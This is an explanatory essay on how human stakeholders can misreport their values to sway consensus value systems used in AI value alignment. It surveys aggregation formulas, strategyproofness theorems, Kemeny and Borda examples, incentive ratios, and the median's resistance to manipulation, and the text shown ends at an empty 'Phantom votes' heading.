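# Strategic misreporting of stakeholder values when value systems are combined into a consensus

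## What a consensus value system is and how a stakeholder can misreport

Value alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values. Much of this work assumes that a system will align with one set of values, whether a single person's or a whole society's. But an AI system that advises a city council or a hospital has to answer to people who disagree about values. In one family of methods, researchers record the values of each stakeholder (each person, group or country whose values count) and compute a single consensus value system from them. A decision-maker then uses the consensus to choose among policies or to set norms, which are rules of behaviour for an AI system or a group.

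*Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) divides the work of building a consensus value system into three steps: finding out which values matter in a given context, estimating each person's value system, and aggregating these systems into one. Its running example is participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. Turnout is low (about 6.5% of residents in Paris in 2023) and the result tends to favour wealthier citizens, so a city might use a consensus value system for the whole population to correct the vote.

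Any stakeholder who knows how the consensus is computed can misreport, which means stating values they do not hold in order to pull the consensus towards the ones they do. Whether misreporting benefits them depends largely on the formula used to combine the values.

### The parts of a value system

*Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) proposed the definition of a value that later work builds on. It defines a value as a label, such as "respect" or "fairness", with two judgement functions that give the label its content. For any action, the first function returns a number from −1 to 1 for how far performing the action promotes the value (positive) or demotes it (negative). The second does the same for not performing the action. Two people can share a label and disagree about the numbers. For example, wearing black at a funeral promotes respect in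 Western cultures, while Asian cultures may favour white.

The rest of the value system is a matrix of priorities. Each entry is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the stakeholder prefers one value to another, with 0.5 meaning indifference. For example, a stakeholder might prefer environmental protection to economic development with a grade of 0.75. With two values and two actions, a complete report contains eight judgements and four priorities.

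### From many reports to one consensus

Write r_i[h] for the number that stakeholder i reports in entry h, c[h] for the consensus number in that entry, and w_i for the stakeholder's influence weight. Influence weights might all equal 1, or they might follow population. The distance between the reports and a candidate consensus is

U_p = ( Σ_i w_i Σ_h | r_i[h] − c[h] |^p )^(1/p)

and the consensus is whichever c makes this smallest. Lera-Leri and colleagues solve the problem twice, once for the judgements and once for the priorities. The parameter p, which runs from 1 to infinity, sets how heavily large disagreements count. At p = 1 a gap of 0.4 counts twice as much as a gap of 0.2; at p = 2 it counts four times as much, and at p = 10 about a thousand times. At p = infinity only the single largest gap matters. The social choice literature, which studies how groups combine preferences, calls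 the p = 1 result utilitarian because it minimises total disagreement. It calls the p = infinity result egalitarian because it does the best it can for the worst-off member.

For any finite p, the consensus can be computed separately for each entry h. Dropping the p-th root does not change which c is best, and it leaves a sum in which c[h] appears only in the terms for entry h. Each c[h] can therefore be found by minimising Σ_i w_i |r_i[h] − c[h]|^p. A stakeholder's report about divorce then has no effect on the consensus about adoption.

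At p = 1, the solution to each small problem is the (weighted) median. Nudging c upwards adds distance to every report below it and removes distance from every report above it, so c settles where the influence on the two sides balances. At p = 2, setting the derivative to zero gives Σ_i w_i (r_i − c) = 0, so c is the weighted mean. As p grows, the largest gap dominates the others and c moves towards the midpoint between the lowest and highest reports. Abia Alonso (2025), in a master's thesis on value aggregation, gives the example of 5, 9 and 10, which have median 9, mean 8 and midpoint 7.5.

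The separation fails when reports must satisfy a joint constraint. If three stakeholders each divide a total weight of 1 among three values and report (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the median for each value is 0.1, and the medians add up to only 0.3. A rule whose output must total 1 has to adjust the entries together.

### Thirty-four European countries

Lera-Leri and colleagues tried their method on the European Values Study, a large survey of attitudes. The stakeholders are 34 countries, and the values are religiosity and permissiveness. A country's priority for religiosity over permissiveness is the share of its respondents who call religion important in their lives. This share runs from 0.22 in Czechia to 0.94 in Georgia.

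The judgements come from two more survey questions, which ask whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples and whether divorce can be justified. The researchers used religious respondents' answers as the judgements of divorce and of adoption by homosexual couples under religiosity, and the other respondents' answers as the judgements under permissiveness. The survey has no questions about *not* adopting or *not* divorcing, so the researchers reversed the sign of the judgements on adopting and divorcing.

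The paper presents this example only as an illustration, not as a realistic insight into European values. No country misreported anything, because the data come from a questionnaire that people answered in 2017, years before the method existed. The figures are therefore a useful baseline for what the rules return when everyone is honest.

With equal influence weights, the truthful consensus on the priority of religiosity is 0.504 at p = 1 and 0.580 at p = infinity, compared with a plain mean of 0.534 across the 34 countries. The p = infinity result is the midpoint of the lowest and highest figures, 0.22 and 0.94. At p = 1, the result is not unique. Seventeen countries lie below 0.5 and seventeen above, and every number between the middle two, Lithuania at 0.48 and Russia at 0.51, gives the same total disagreement. The computed value of 0.504 is therefore arbitrary, and an equally valid 0.49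 would have put permissiveness first.

When influence weights follow population, the consensus at p = 1 drops to 0.444 and favours permissiveness, because large countries such as Germany, France and Great Britain lean that way. At p = infinity, the consensus stays at 0.580, because the size of the largest gap does not depend on population.

The judgements behave less neatly. The table sets the extreme reports beside the consensus with equal influence weights.

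| Entry | Lowest report | Highest report | Midpoint | Consensus, p = 1 | Consensus, p = infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority of religiosity over permissiveness | 0.22 (Czechia) | 0.94 (Georgia) | 0.580 | 0.504 | 0.580 |
| Religiosity's judgement of adoption | −0.83 (Azerbaijan) | 0.54 (Iceland) | −0.145 | −0.288 | −0.158 |
| Religiosity's judgement of divorce | −0.50 (Georgia) | 0.56 (Sweden) | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.029 |
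| Permissiveness's judgement of adoption | −0.85 (Azerbaijan) | 0.70 (Iceland) | −0.075 | −0.054 | −0.077 |
| Permissiveness's judgement of divorce | −0.45 (Armenia) | 0.76 (Sweden) | 0.155 | 0.318 | 0.234 |

The last row is well off its midpoint because the formula for p = infinity does not fix every entry. The distance in that case is the largest gap over all the judgements together, and the widest disagreement is about permissiveness and adoption. That entry has to sit at its midpoint, where the largest gap is 0.775. Any other entry can take any value that keeps its own gaps no larger than 0.775, so for permissiveness and divorce, anything from −0.015 to 0.325 is equally good. The midpoint is still the natural choice for every entry, since the answers for large finite p converge there.

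### Three kinds of misreport

The simplest misreport is to overstate a weight. For example, a stakeholder whose honest priority for privacy over convenience is 0.6 might report 1, which keeps the true order of the two values but exaggerates the strength of the preference. Some methods require weights that add up to 1, so a stakeholder who raises the weight on one value must lower it on another.

Overstating the weight placed on a value can also give a stakeholder more influence over the group's judgement under that value. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sorts stakeholders into groups and finds one agreement for each group. If a stakeholder puts weight ω on a value, the formula multiplies the penalty for any departure from their own judgements under that value by 1/(1 − ω)². The group's agreed judgement is therefore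 an average in which each stakeholder's judgement counts in proportion to that factor.

In their worked example, four friends rate the safety of a private car at 7, 3, 3 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 7, and put weights of 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4 on safety. If all four stay in one group, the formula gives an agreed rating of about 3.1. If the first friend falsely claims a weight of 0.9 and changes nothing else, the rating rises to about 6.6. A false weight cannot change the rating in the 2022 method, which computes judgements and priorities separately.

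A stakeholder can falsify a ranking by changing the order of their values. For example, a stakeholder who ranks cost-effectiveness first and nature second, and who fears that nature will win overall, might put nature last. In practice, the stakeholder may never write a ranking down. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, used data from a Dutch municipality that asked residents to divide 100 points among six energy policies and explain their choices. Each resident's ranking of values was estimated by scoring each value by the points the resident had given to policies related to it.

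In one example from that article, the resident gives 30, 40, 10 and 20 points to the first four policies, and nature and landscape ranks second of five values with a score of 90. If the resident had moved the 20 points from the fourth policy (large-scale generation in a few places) to the third (leaving it to the market), the score would have fallen to 70, tied with the lowest-ranked value. Moving the points has a drawback, because the municipality also learns from them which policies the resident supports.

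In the third kind, a stakeholder misreports how much they think an action promotes or demotes a value. Suppose they object to a new road because of its cost, and expect safety to be the top priority in the consensus. They can falsely report that they think the road demotes safety, so that their objection rests on the value that will count most. This is probably the hardest of the three to detect, because nobody else can check what a person thinks safety implies.

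Abia Alonso and colleagues propose, for other reasons, an arrangement that would close this route to misreporting. Under "universal judgements", everyone shares one definition of each value, and only their priorities are aggregated. They think this suits traffic policy, where nearly everyone associates security with the risk of accidents. It suits gun policy only after people have agreed on a definition, since some associate security with gun control and others with being able to defend themselves with a gun. Stakeholders would then presumably have an incentive to misreport their views while the definition is being agreed.

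### When a misreport pays

Economists call a rule strategyproof if no participant can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting, and manipulable otherwise. A single combination of reports in which one stakeholder gains by lying makes a rule manipulable, even if that stakeholder would need to know everyone else's report to spot the chance. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to AI systems that learn from people's preferences, and points out that a self-serving misreport harms everyone else. *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging* (2011), which studies ways of combining the beliefs or goals of several agents, argues that strategyproofness matters because without it one may doubt that the result represents the group at all.

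The definition speaks of results that a stakeholder prefers, and a value system does not settle which those are. It records how someone judges actions and ranks values, and leaves open how they would compare two possible consensuses. Dokow and Falik (2012), in *Models of Manipulation on Aggregation of Binary Evaluations*, met the same difficulty with groups that combine yes-or-no positions on several issues, and concluded that manipulation has no canonical definition there. The usual remedy is to assume distance-based preferences: a stakeholder prefers whichever consensus lies closer to their own value system. An example on a single scale:

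- Three stakeholders hold priorities of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, and the rule takes the mean, so honest reports give 0.50.
- If the first reports 0.75 instead, the mean rises to 0.55, which is closer to 0.60, so the misreport pays and the mean is manipulable.

The median of the same reports would have stayed at 0.50, and the midpoint would have moved further than the mean did, to 0.575.

The usual measure of distance between rankings is the Kemeny distance, the number of pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite order. In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Lederer (2026) asks whether a voter who ranks a over b over c would rather see the result b, a, c or c, a, b. The first reverses one of the voter's pairs and the second reverses two, so the voter prefers the first if we assume that voters prefer results closer to their own ranking.

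Lederer defends the assumption by pointing out that people who follow the common practice of choosing the ranking with the smallest total distance to the voters' rankings already assume that voters want a close result. The same defense applies to the formula for U_p, which is meant to keep the distance from a stakeholder's report small. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues explicitly build the assumption into their method by giving each stakeholder a utility that peaks at the stakeholder's own value system and falls in every direction away from it.

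On a single scale, it is clear which of two consensuses is closer to a stakeholder's value system, but with several entries the answer can depend on how distance is measured. For example, one consensus might differ from the value system by 0.3 in one entry and match it in another, while a second differs by 0.2 in both. The first is closer by total distance (0.3 against 0.4), and the second is closer by largest gap (0.2 against 0.3). A proof that a rule is strategyproof therefore holds for a particular way of measuring distance, and a stakeholder who measures it differently may still gain by lying.

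### What research on value aggregation has checked

In 2025 Abia Alonso and colleagues counted only one published algorithm for aggregating value systems, the one from 2022. That count is somewhat low now and may have been slightly low then. *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, by Trevorrow and Ajmeri, compares its method with one by Salas-Molina and colleagues that uses several values of p at once. Abia Alonso's thesis adds two more methods, and the decentralised method of 2026 is another.

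None of this work appears to analyse manipulation. Abia Alonso and colleagues write that research on preference aggregation emphasises the classical axioms of social choice, while value-system aggregation puts ethical properties and the needs of the application first. This difference may partly explain why manipulation has not been analysed.

Trevorrow and Ajmeri come closest to studying this kind of misreporting. They ask people which ethical principle they favour as well as what they value, and derive p from the answers. They note that someone who realises they are in the minority might claim to be more egalitarian than they are, to give their own values more weight in the consensus. They rule this out by assuming that respondents answer behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", as if they did not know their own position in society. This assumption is reasonable for a survey whose respondents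 did not expect their answers to be used to set p, but it would be much harder to defend if a city or a company had announced that use. The evidence on manipulation has to come from related fields, which study rankings, positions on a single scale and sets of yes-or-no judgements, and it applies to value systems only to the extent that they resemble one of these.

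## The impossibility view: no fair rule for ranking values is proof against misreporting

Among the neighbouring fields that study strategic reporting, research on rankings has the most pessimistic results. Its central claim, applied to values, is that when stakeholders rank four or more values, every fair rule for combining their rankings sometimes lets a stakeholder gain by misreporting. Designers who accept this impossibility view stop looking for a rule that never rewards misreporting, and instead look for rules under which advantageous misreports are rare, small or hard to find. The claim rests on two theorems, one from the 1970s about choosing a single winner and one from 2026 about choosing a whole ranking.

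### Choosing one value: the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (1975) each proved a theorem that applies when, for example, a city wants to choose one value as its top priority. Two or more stakeholders each rank a finite list of values without ties, and a rule picks one winner for every possible combination of rankings. If at least three values can win and the rule is strategyproof, meaning that no stakeholder can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking, then the rule is a dictatorship. The same stakeholder always gets their favourite among the values that can win, whatever the others report.

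Each condition matters. When only two values can win, a majority vote is strategyproof, because a vote for the less-liked value can only help that value win. A rule that ignores all but two of ten listed values also escapes the theorem, since the condition counts only values that can win. The theorem also requires the rule to accept every possible ranking. If stakeholders' preferences follow a known pattern, strategyproof rules can exist, the best-known being the median of positions on a single scale. Finally, the reports alone must determine the winner. A rule that draws one stakeholder at random and adopts their favourite is strategyproof, because the person drawn gets what they asked for and nobody else's report has any effect.

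A proof by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg illustrates the idea. With two stakeholders, A and B, and A's report fixed, B's menu is the set of values that B can make win by submitting some report. Under a strategyproof rule, B's honest report always makes B's favorite value on the menu win, since otherwise B would gain by submitting a report that does. The same holds with A and B exchanged. The proof then takes four steps to determine what the menu can look like.

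1. A's favourite value, x, is always on B's menu. Some combination of reports makes x win. If B submits the report from that combination, A is able to get x, so A's honest report does get it.
2. The menu depends only on which value A puts first. Suppose two reports by A both put x first, but only one of them leaves z on the menu. If B ranks z first and x second, that report makes z win and the other makes x win. An A whose honest ranking makes z win would gain by submitting the other.
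3. The menu contains either x alone or every value that can win. Suppose it contained x and y but not z. Let A rank x first and z above y, and let B rank z first and y second. Then y wins. If A submitted a copy of B's ranking, z would win, and A prefers z to y.
4. Whichever of these holds for one favourite holds for all. Suppose the menu were x alone when A puts x first, and every value when A puts y first. Let A rank y first and x above z, and let B rank z first. Then z wins, and A would gain by claiming x as a favourite.

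So either A's favourite always wins or B's always does. Induction extends the result to more stakeholders. Steps 2 to 4 each use a stakeholder with a specially chosen ranking, so the proof only works if the rule accepts every ranking.

### A misreport under the Borda count

The best-known rule for producing a whole ranking is probably the Borda count. With four values, each stakeholder's top value gets 3 points, the second 2, the third 1 and the last 0, and the consensus orders the values by their totals. Suppose the values are safety (S), privacy (P), fairness (F) and efficiency (E). Stakeholders A and B rank them S > P > F > E, while stakeholder C ranks them P > S > F > E.

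| C's report | S | P | F | E | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, S, F, E (honest) | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | S, P, F, E |
| P, F, E, S (false) | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 | P, S, F, E |

By moving safety from second place to last, C makes the consensus ranking match C's true ranking exactly. Moving it only to third would leave safety and privacy tied on 7 points.

C's two reports both rank privacy above safety and differ only in where they place fairness and efficiency relative to safety, yet the consensus order of privacy and safety flips. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. With three or more items, any rule that follows the stakeholders wherever they all agree, and orders each pair only by how they order that pair, is a dictatorship. Arrow's theorem is closely related to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, and *A Theorem on Preference Aggregation*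 (Barberà, 2003) derives both from a single more general theorem.

C's misreport fails under the Kemeny rule. The rule returns the ranking with the least total Kemeny distance to the reports, and is therefore the ranking counterpart of the utilitarian consensus. If C reports P, F, E, S, then S, P, F, E is at distance 0 from A and B and 3 from C, a total of 3. The ranking C wants is at distance 1 from A, 1 from B and 2 from C's false report, a total of 4. No other report would help C either. A ranking that differs from A's and B's on d pairs adds 2d to their combined distance and reduces the distance to C's report by at most d, so S, P, F, E always has the smallest total.

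### Why the older theorem does not settle the matter for rankings

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not directly apply when each possible consensus ranking is treated as a candidate and stakeholders have distance-based preferences. Four values give 24 rankings, which meets the theorem's requirement of at least three possible results. But the theorem also assumes that a stakeholder might order these 24 results in any way, and there are about 6 × 10²³ ways to do that. Under distance-based preferences, a stakeholder's own ranking determines how they compare all 24 results, so only 24 patterns of preference are possible.

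The proof then fails at step 2, which uses a stakeholder who puts any chosen result first and any other second. A stakeholder whose own ranking is S, P, F, E cannot put the reverse order, E, F, P, S, second, because it is furthest from that ranking and so their least favourite.

Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers (2025), in *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff*, point out that the Kemeny distance strongly restricts what stakeholders can want, and that this restriction leaves room for strategyproof rules that are not dictatorships. When stakeholders may differ in how they compare rankings other than their own, an earlier result by Bonkoungou implies that any strategyproof rule that treats all items alike must be a dictatorship. Whether a *fair* strategyproof rule exists under the Kemeny distance was a separate question that stayed open until 2026.

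### Majority cycles and the Kemeny rule

No fair rule is proof against misreporting partly because majorities can contradict one another. Suppose three stakeholders rank safety (S), privacy (P) and fairness (F) in the orders S, P, F; P, F, S; and F, S, P. Two of the three put safety above privacy, two put privacy above fairness, and two put fairness above safety. These majorities form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all of them.

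Deciding each pair of values by majority vote would be strategyproof if the consensus did not have to be a ranking. A false report about a pair can only add a vote to the side the stakeholder opposes, and it has no effect on other pairs. But when the majorities form a cycle, a rule that must output a ranking has to overrule at least one of them, and the reports about the other pairs influence which one it overrules.

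With an odd number of stakeholders and no cycle, the Kemeny rule returns the majority ranking. A single stakeholder can therefore gain only if the majorities form a cycle before or after the misreport. In the three-way example, the rankings S, P, F; P, F, S; and F, S, P all have a total distance of 4, so the Kemeny rule needs a tie-break that favours some values over others. More generally, Athanasoglou and colleagues show that a rule that treats all stakeholders alike, treats all values alike and always returns one ranking exists only if every prime factor of the number of stakeholders is larger than the number of values. This rules out any even number of stakeholders.

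*Strategyproof and efficient preference aggregation with Kemeny-based criteria* (Athanasoglou, 2014) proves that with three values and an odd number of stakeholders, the Kemeny rule is strategyproof even when there are cycles. An egalitarian counterpart, which Athanasoglou calls a Rawlsian rule, is not strategyproof even under these conditions. It minimizes the distance to the stakeholder furthest from the chosen ranking, then to the next furthest, and so on. If two stakeholders hold S, P, F and a third holds F, S, P, this rule returns S, F, P, which is at distance 1 from everyone. If one of the first two instead reports P, S, F, the rule returns S, P, F, which is that stakeholder's true ranking.

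With four values the Kemeny rule fails as well. Athanasoglou's example has five stakeholders. With the items renamed as values, they rank them as follows:

- Stakeholder 1: S, P, F, E
- Stakeholder 2: S, E, P, F
- Stakeholder 3: F, S, E, P
- Stakeholder 4: P, F, S, E
- Stakeholder 5: E, F, P, S

If every stakeholder reports honestly, the consensus is F, S, E, P, with a total distance of 12, and it disagrees with stakeholder 1's ranking on three pairs. If stakeholder 1 instead swaps their top two values and reports P, S, F, E, the consensus becomes P, F, S, E, which disagrees with their true ranking on only two pairs. Neither result depends on a tie-break. The table shows which value comes out ahead in each pair.

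| Pair | Stakeholder 1's true view | Majority, honest | Consensus, honest | Majority, after the misreport | Consensus, after the misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S and P | S | S, 3–2 | S | P, 3–2 | P |
| S and F | S | F, 3–2 | F | F, 3–2 | F |
| S and E | S | S, 4–1 | S | S, 4–1 | S |
| P and F | P | P, 3–2 | F | P, 3–2 | P |
| P and E | P | E, 3–2 | E | E, 3–2 | P |
| F and E | F | F, 3–2 | F | F, 3–2 | F |

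When all stakeholders report honestly, the majority preferences contain several cycles, and breaking them all with the least disagreement means overruling the majority for privacy over fairness. Stakeholder 1 belongs to that majority. If stakeholder 1 falsely claims to prefer privacy to safety, the cycles change, and the majority to overrule becomes the one for efficiency over privacy, which stakeholder 1 opposes. Stakeholder 1 loses safety over privacy in the final ranking but gains privacy over fairness and privacy over efficiency.

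### Which gains should count

Before 2026, researchers got different answers partly because they defined manipulation differently. Walter Bossert and Ton Storcken, who first used the Kemeny distance to study manipulation in 1992, wanted a rule to withstand misreports by groups acting together as well as by individuals. As Athanasoglou restates their theorem, no rule can do this for more than three items if every ranking is a possible result and the rule satisfies extrema independence, a technical condition that limits how it may respond to certain changes in extreme rankings. For an even number of stakeholders, a weaker form of the condition is enough for the theorem to hold.

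Resistance to group misreporting is a demanding requirement. Athanasoglou gives an example with only three values, where no individual can profit from misreporting under the Kemeny rule. Five stakeholders report S, P, F; F, P, S; F, S, P; S, P, F; and P, F, S. The majorities form a cycle, three rankings tie, and the tie-break selects P, F, S. If the third and fourth stakeholders both report S, F, P, that ranking becomes the consensus, and each of them disagrees with the consensus on one pair instead of two. The 1992 theorem therefore rules out even rules that no single stakeholder could exploit, and it left open the question about individual misreports.

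By contrast, *Strategy-proof preference aggregation* (Bossert and Sprumont, 2014) counts far fewer misreports as successful. Under its definition, a misreport succeeds only if the new consensus lies between the honest consensus and the stakeholder's own ranking. The new consensus must therefore preserve the order of every pair on which those two agree. The stakeholder then wins some pairs and loses none, so the gain is beyond dispute. Three classes of rules pass this test: generalised versions of the Kemeny rule, rules that repair the majority relation when it contains cycles, and rules that improve on a fixed status quo. The Borda count fails it, because C's misreport made the consensus identical to C's own ranking.

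Stakeholder 1's misreport under the Kemeny rule does not count as manipulation in this sense, because the honest consensus put safety above privacy, as stakeholder 1 does, and the new one reverses that pair. Athanasoglou argues that this test is too lenient, using an example with seven voters and six items. One voter ranks an item fifth, but the honest Kemeny consensus puts it first. By misreporting, the voter moves the item to last place and reduces their disagreements with the consensus from six pairs to three. This still does not count as manipulation, because the voter ranks the item above their sixth choice and the new consensus reverses that pair. It seems hard to believe that a real voter would refuse this trade.

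If any reduction in Kemeny distance counts as a gain, the Kemeny rule and the status-quo rules are all manipulable with four or more values. The status-quo rules can also ignore the stakeholders almost completely. Athanasoglou constructs a case with four values in which the resulting ranking disagrees with each of three stakeholders on five of the six pairs, although another ranking would disagree with each of them on only one.

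Eleven years later, Athanasoglou and colleagues found the first family of rules that meets the stricter standard without being constant or dictatorial, which they call semi-dictator rules. In a version with two stakeholders, A and B, and four values, A's ranking becomes the consensus, except that B decides the order of A's top two values. With two stakeholders, these rules (with dictatorship as the limiting case) are the only strategyproof ones that treat all values alike and keep the order of every pair on which the stakeholders agree. Few cities would accept such a rule, because A decides almost everything. The researchers also used a computer to find a strategyproof rule for four values that treats two stakeholders alike and respects their agreements. It singles out one value and ranks it as low as those agreements allow.

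### The 2026 theorem

Lederer and Manuel Eberl showed that such exceptions are limited. Their theorem covers rules that are anonymous (they treat all stakeholders alike) and satisfy unanimity (the consensus ranks one value above another whenever every stakeholder does). No such rule is strategyproof if there are five or more values and an even number of stakeholders, or four values and a number of stakeholders divisible by four.

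A rule can satisfy any two of anonymity, unanimity and strategyproofness. A rule that always returns the same ranking is anonymous and strategyproof but violates unanimity. A dictatorship is strategyproof and satisfies unanimity but is not anonymous. The Kemeny rule is anonymous and satisfies unanimity but is not strategyproof.

Eberl and Lederer proved the theorem by computer. For a fixed number of values and stakeholders, there are finitely many combinations of reports, so the conditions for a suitable rule can be written as a logical formula. With five values and two stakeholders, there are 14,400 combinations of rankings, and the rule must choose one of 120 rankings for each. The formula has 227,880 variables, each standing for a statement such as "this ranking is the result for these reports", and about 59 million clauses that encode the conditions. They used a SAT solver, a program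 that determines whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a formula, and it found in less than a minute that none does. It found the same for four values and four stakeholders.

Two arguments extend the impossibility from these cases to larger numbers of stakeholders and values. If a suitable rule existed for eight stakeholders, one could build a suitable rule for four by counting each report twice. If one existed for six values, one could build one for five by adding a dummy value at the bottom of every stakeholder's ranking, applying the rule and deleting the dummy from the result. Since no suitable rule exists for the smaller cases, none exists for the larger ones.

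The proof gives little insight into why the conditions are incompatible. The shortest version in ordinary language that Eberl and Lederer could extract, for five values and two stakeholders, is more than 20 pages long and applies strategyproofness more than 3,000 times. They checked the whole theorem in Isabelle, a program that verifies each step of a proof, so its correctness is not in serious doubt.

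The impossibility for four or more values does not hold for every number of stakeholders. The same computer search found anonymous, unanimous and strategyproof rules for four values with three or five stakeholders, and the theorem does not cover odd numbers in general. With five or more values and an odd number of stakeholders, the impossibility also holds if the consensus must follow the stakeholders wherever all but one of them agree, which is a mild demand in a group of hundreds. Eberl and Lederer also proved by hand that, with four or more values and any odd number of stakeholders from nine up, no strategyproof rule can return the majority ranking whenever the majorities form one, as the Kemeny rule does.

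A more basic objection concerns the Kemeny distance. A stakeholder who holds S, P, F is at distance 1 from both P, S, F and S, F, P, and so by assumption is indifferent between them. But many people would mind P, S, F more, because it replaces their top value, while S, F, P only swaps the lower two. Athanasoglou and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and Lederer notes that a different distance might lead to different results. A different distance would help only if all stakeholders used the same one and the designer knew which.

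### How much a misreport can gain

A manipulable rule might still be acceptable if stakeholders could gain very little by misreporting. Lederer counts a stakeholder's utility as the number of pairs on which the consensus agrees with their true ranking. A rule's incentive ratio is the largest factor by which a misreport can multiply that utility, over all possible reports and any number of stakeholders. A rule with a ratio of 1 is strategyproof. In the Borda example, C went from five pairs to six, a factor of 1.2. In the Kemeny example, stakeholder 1 went from three to four, a factor of about 1.33. In some other settings, such as certain markets and one method of dividing a budget by approval votes, the ratio is 2, so a misreport can at most double a participant's utility.

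The worst cases for rankings are much worse. Here m is the number of values.

| Rule | Incentive ratio | 4 values | 5 values | 10 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count and other rules that give points for positions | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded |
| Least sum of Kemeny distances raised to a power p above 1 | m(m − 1)/2 | 6 | 10 | 45 |
| Kemeny rule (p = 1) | between m(m − 1)/2 − m and m(m − 1)/2 | 2 to 6 | 5 to 10 | 35 to 45 |
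| Minimal Compromise rule | m − 2 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Under the Borda count, the proportional gain from misreporting has no bound, because a stakeholder who disagrees with the consensus on every pair can still gain agreement by misreporting, and any gain from zero is an infinite multiple. That gain may be only one pair, but Lederer shows that it can also reach about m²/4 pairs when each position earns strictly more points than the one below it.

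The rules in the second row are the ranking counterparts of U_p for p above 1. Their ratio is the highest possible finite value, because in the worst case a stakeholder goes from agreeing with the consensus on one pair to agreeing on all of them. For example, suppose there are four values, p = 2, and two rankings, X and Y, that disagree on five of the six pairs. A stakeholder holds Y, and when they report it honestly, X and Y tie for best and the tie-break selects X. Their honest report adds 5² = 25 to the penalty on X and nothing to the penalty on Y. If they instead report the exact reverse of X, they add 6² = 36 to X and 1 to Y. The difference grows from 25 to 35, and Y wins. At p = 1 the difference is 5 either way, so this particular misreport achieves nothing.

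The Minimal Compromise rule, which orders values by the worst position any stakeholder gives them, has the lowest ratio in the table. Lederer proves that no rule can have a lower ratio if it respects unanimity and scores each value by how often it appears in each position. But in a large group, every value is probably ranked last by at least one stakeholder, in which case all the values tie and the tie-break determines the consensus.

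### A profitable misreport exists, but it may be rare

Defenders of ordinary rules reply that these theorems do not show that profitable misreports are common, because a rule counts as manipulable if even one combination of reports makes misreporting profitable. The incentive ratio has the same limitation because it describes only the worst case. For example, Lederer's worst case for the Kemeny rule requires two nearly opposite rankings to tie for best and one stakeholder to be able to decide between them.

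A stakeholder also has to know when misreporting would help. Gori (2019) reports an argument by the political scientist Hannu Nurmi that rules for choosing a winner differ markedly in how much a manipulator must know. Under plurality, where the item with the most first places wins, knowing how many first places each item has is enough. Under the alternative vote, which eliminates items in rounds, a manipulator typically needs to know everybody's full ranking. Nurmi considers these differences more important than the finding that all the rules are manipulable.

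The examples with four values suggest a similar contrast. Under the Borda count, C only needed to know that safety was privacy's main rival, and anyone can think of ranking the rival last. Under the Kemeny rule, stakeholder 1 needed to know how the group had voted on all six pairs, five of which were decided by one vote, and then had to work out which majority the rule would overrule next. A stakeholder who guessed wrong might only give the other side a majority for privacy over safety. If the majorities had formed no cycle before or after the misreport, that loss would have been its only possible effect.

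Lederer accepts that effort of this kind could deter people from misreporting, which is why he measures incentive ratios. The high ratios weaken the deterrent, because a large possible gain can justify a lot of effort. They do not measure how often people have an opportunity to gain by misreporting. That depends on the size of the group and how its opinions divide, so estimating it takes simulations and experiments.

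## The case for the utilitarian consensus: medians reward honest reports

The theorems about rankings do not rule out a strategyproof rule for positions on a single scale, which make up much of a value system. Somebody whose own priority is 0.6 presumably prefers a consensus of 0.5 to one of 0.3. On such a scale, the utilitarian consensus is the median report, and no stakeholder can gain by misreporting when the consensus is the median. A designer who wants the utilitarian consensus therefore doesn't have to change it to make it strategyproof.

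### Why lying to a median does not pay

The argument needs only the assumption that stakeholders' preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one favourite point on the scale and likes other points less the further they lie from it on either side. Distance-based preferences are a special case. A single-peaked stakeholder may also mind an overshoot more than an undershoot of the same size.

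Take an odd number of stakeholders, and let m be the median when one of them, whose true position is r, reports honestly.

1. If r equals m, the consensus is already this stakeholder's favourite point.
2. If r is below m, any other report up to m leaves the median where it is, because the reports above m still do not make a majority.
3. If r is below m and the stakeholder reports something above m, one report crosses from the lower side to the upper side. The median then stays put or rises, and rising takes it further from r.
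4. If r is above m, the same reasoning applies in mirror image.

The argument holds whether or not the other reports are honest, so a stakeholder does not need to guess what others will report. It also holds for unequal influence weights if one counts weight instead of people.

Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems*, a survey of rules for placing a shared building among people who each want it nearby, that groups cannot gain by misreporting together either. A group can raise the median only if at least one member at or below it reports something above it, and that member ends up worse off. The Kemeny rule does not rule out such gains, even with three values.

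No other member of the U_p family has this protection. For any p between 1 and infinity, the consensus moves whenever any report moves, so a stakeholder whose value is slightly above it can pull it closer by reporting a little more than they believe. At p = infinity, the consensus is the midpoint of the two extreme reports, and a stakeholder who submits one of them can also pull it closer by exaggerating.

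The weak point is the assumption that preferences are single-peaked. The proof does not cover a stakeholder who would accept strict privacy rules or none at all but regards a half-measure as the worst outcome.

### Phantom votes

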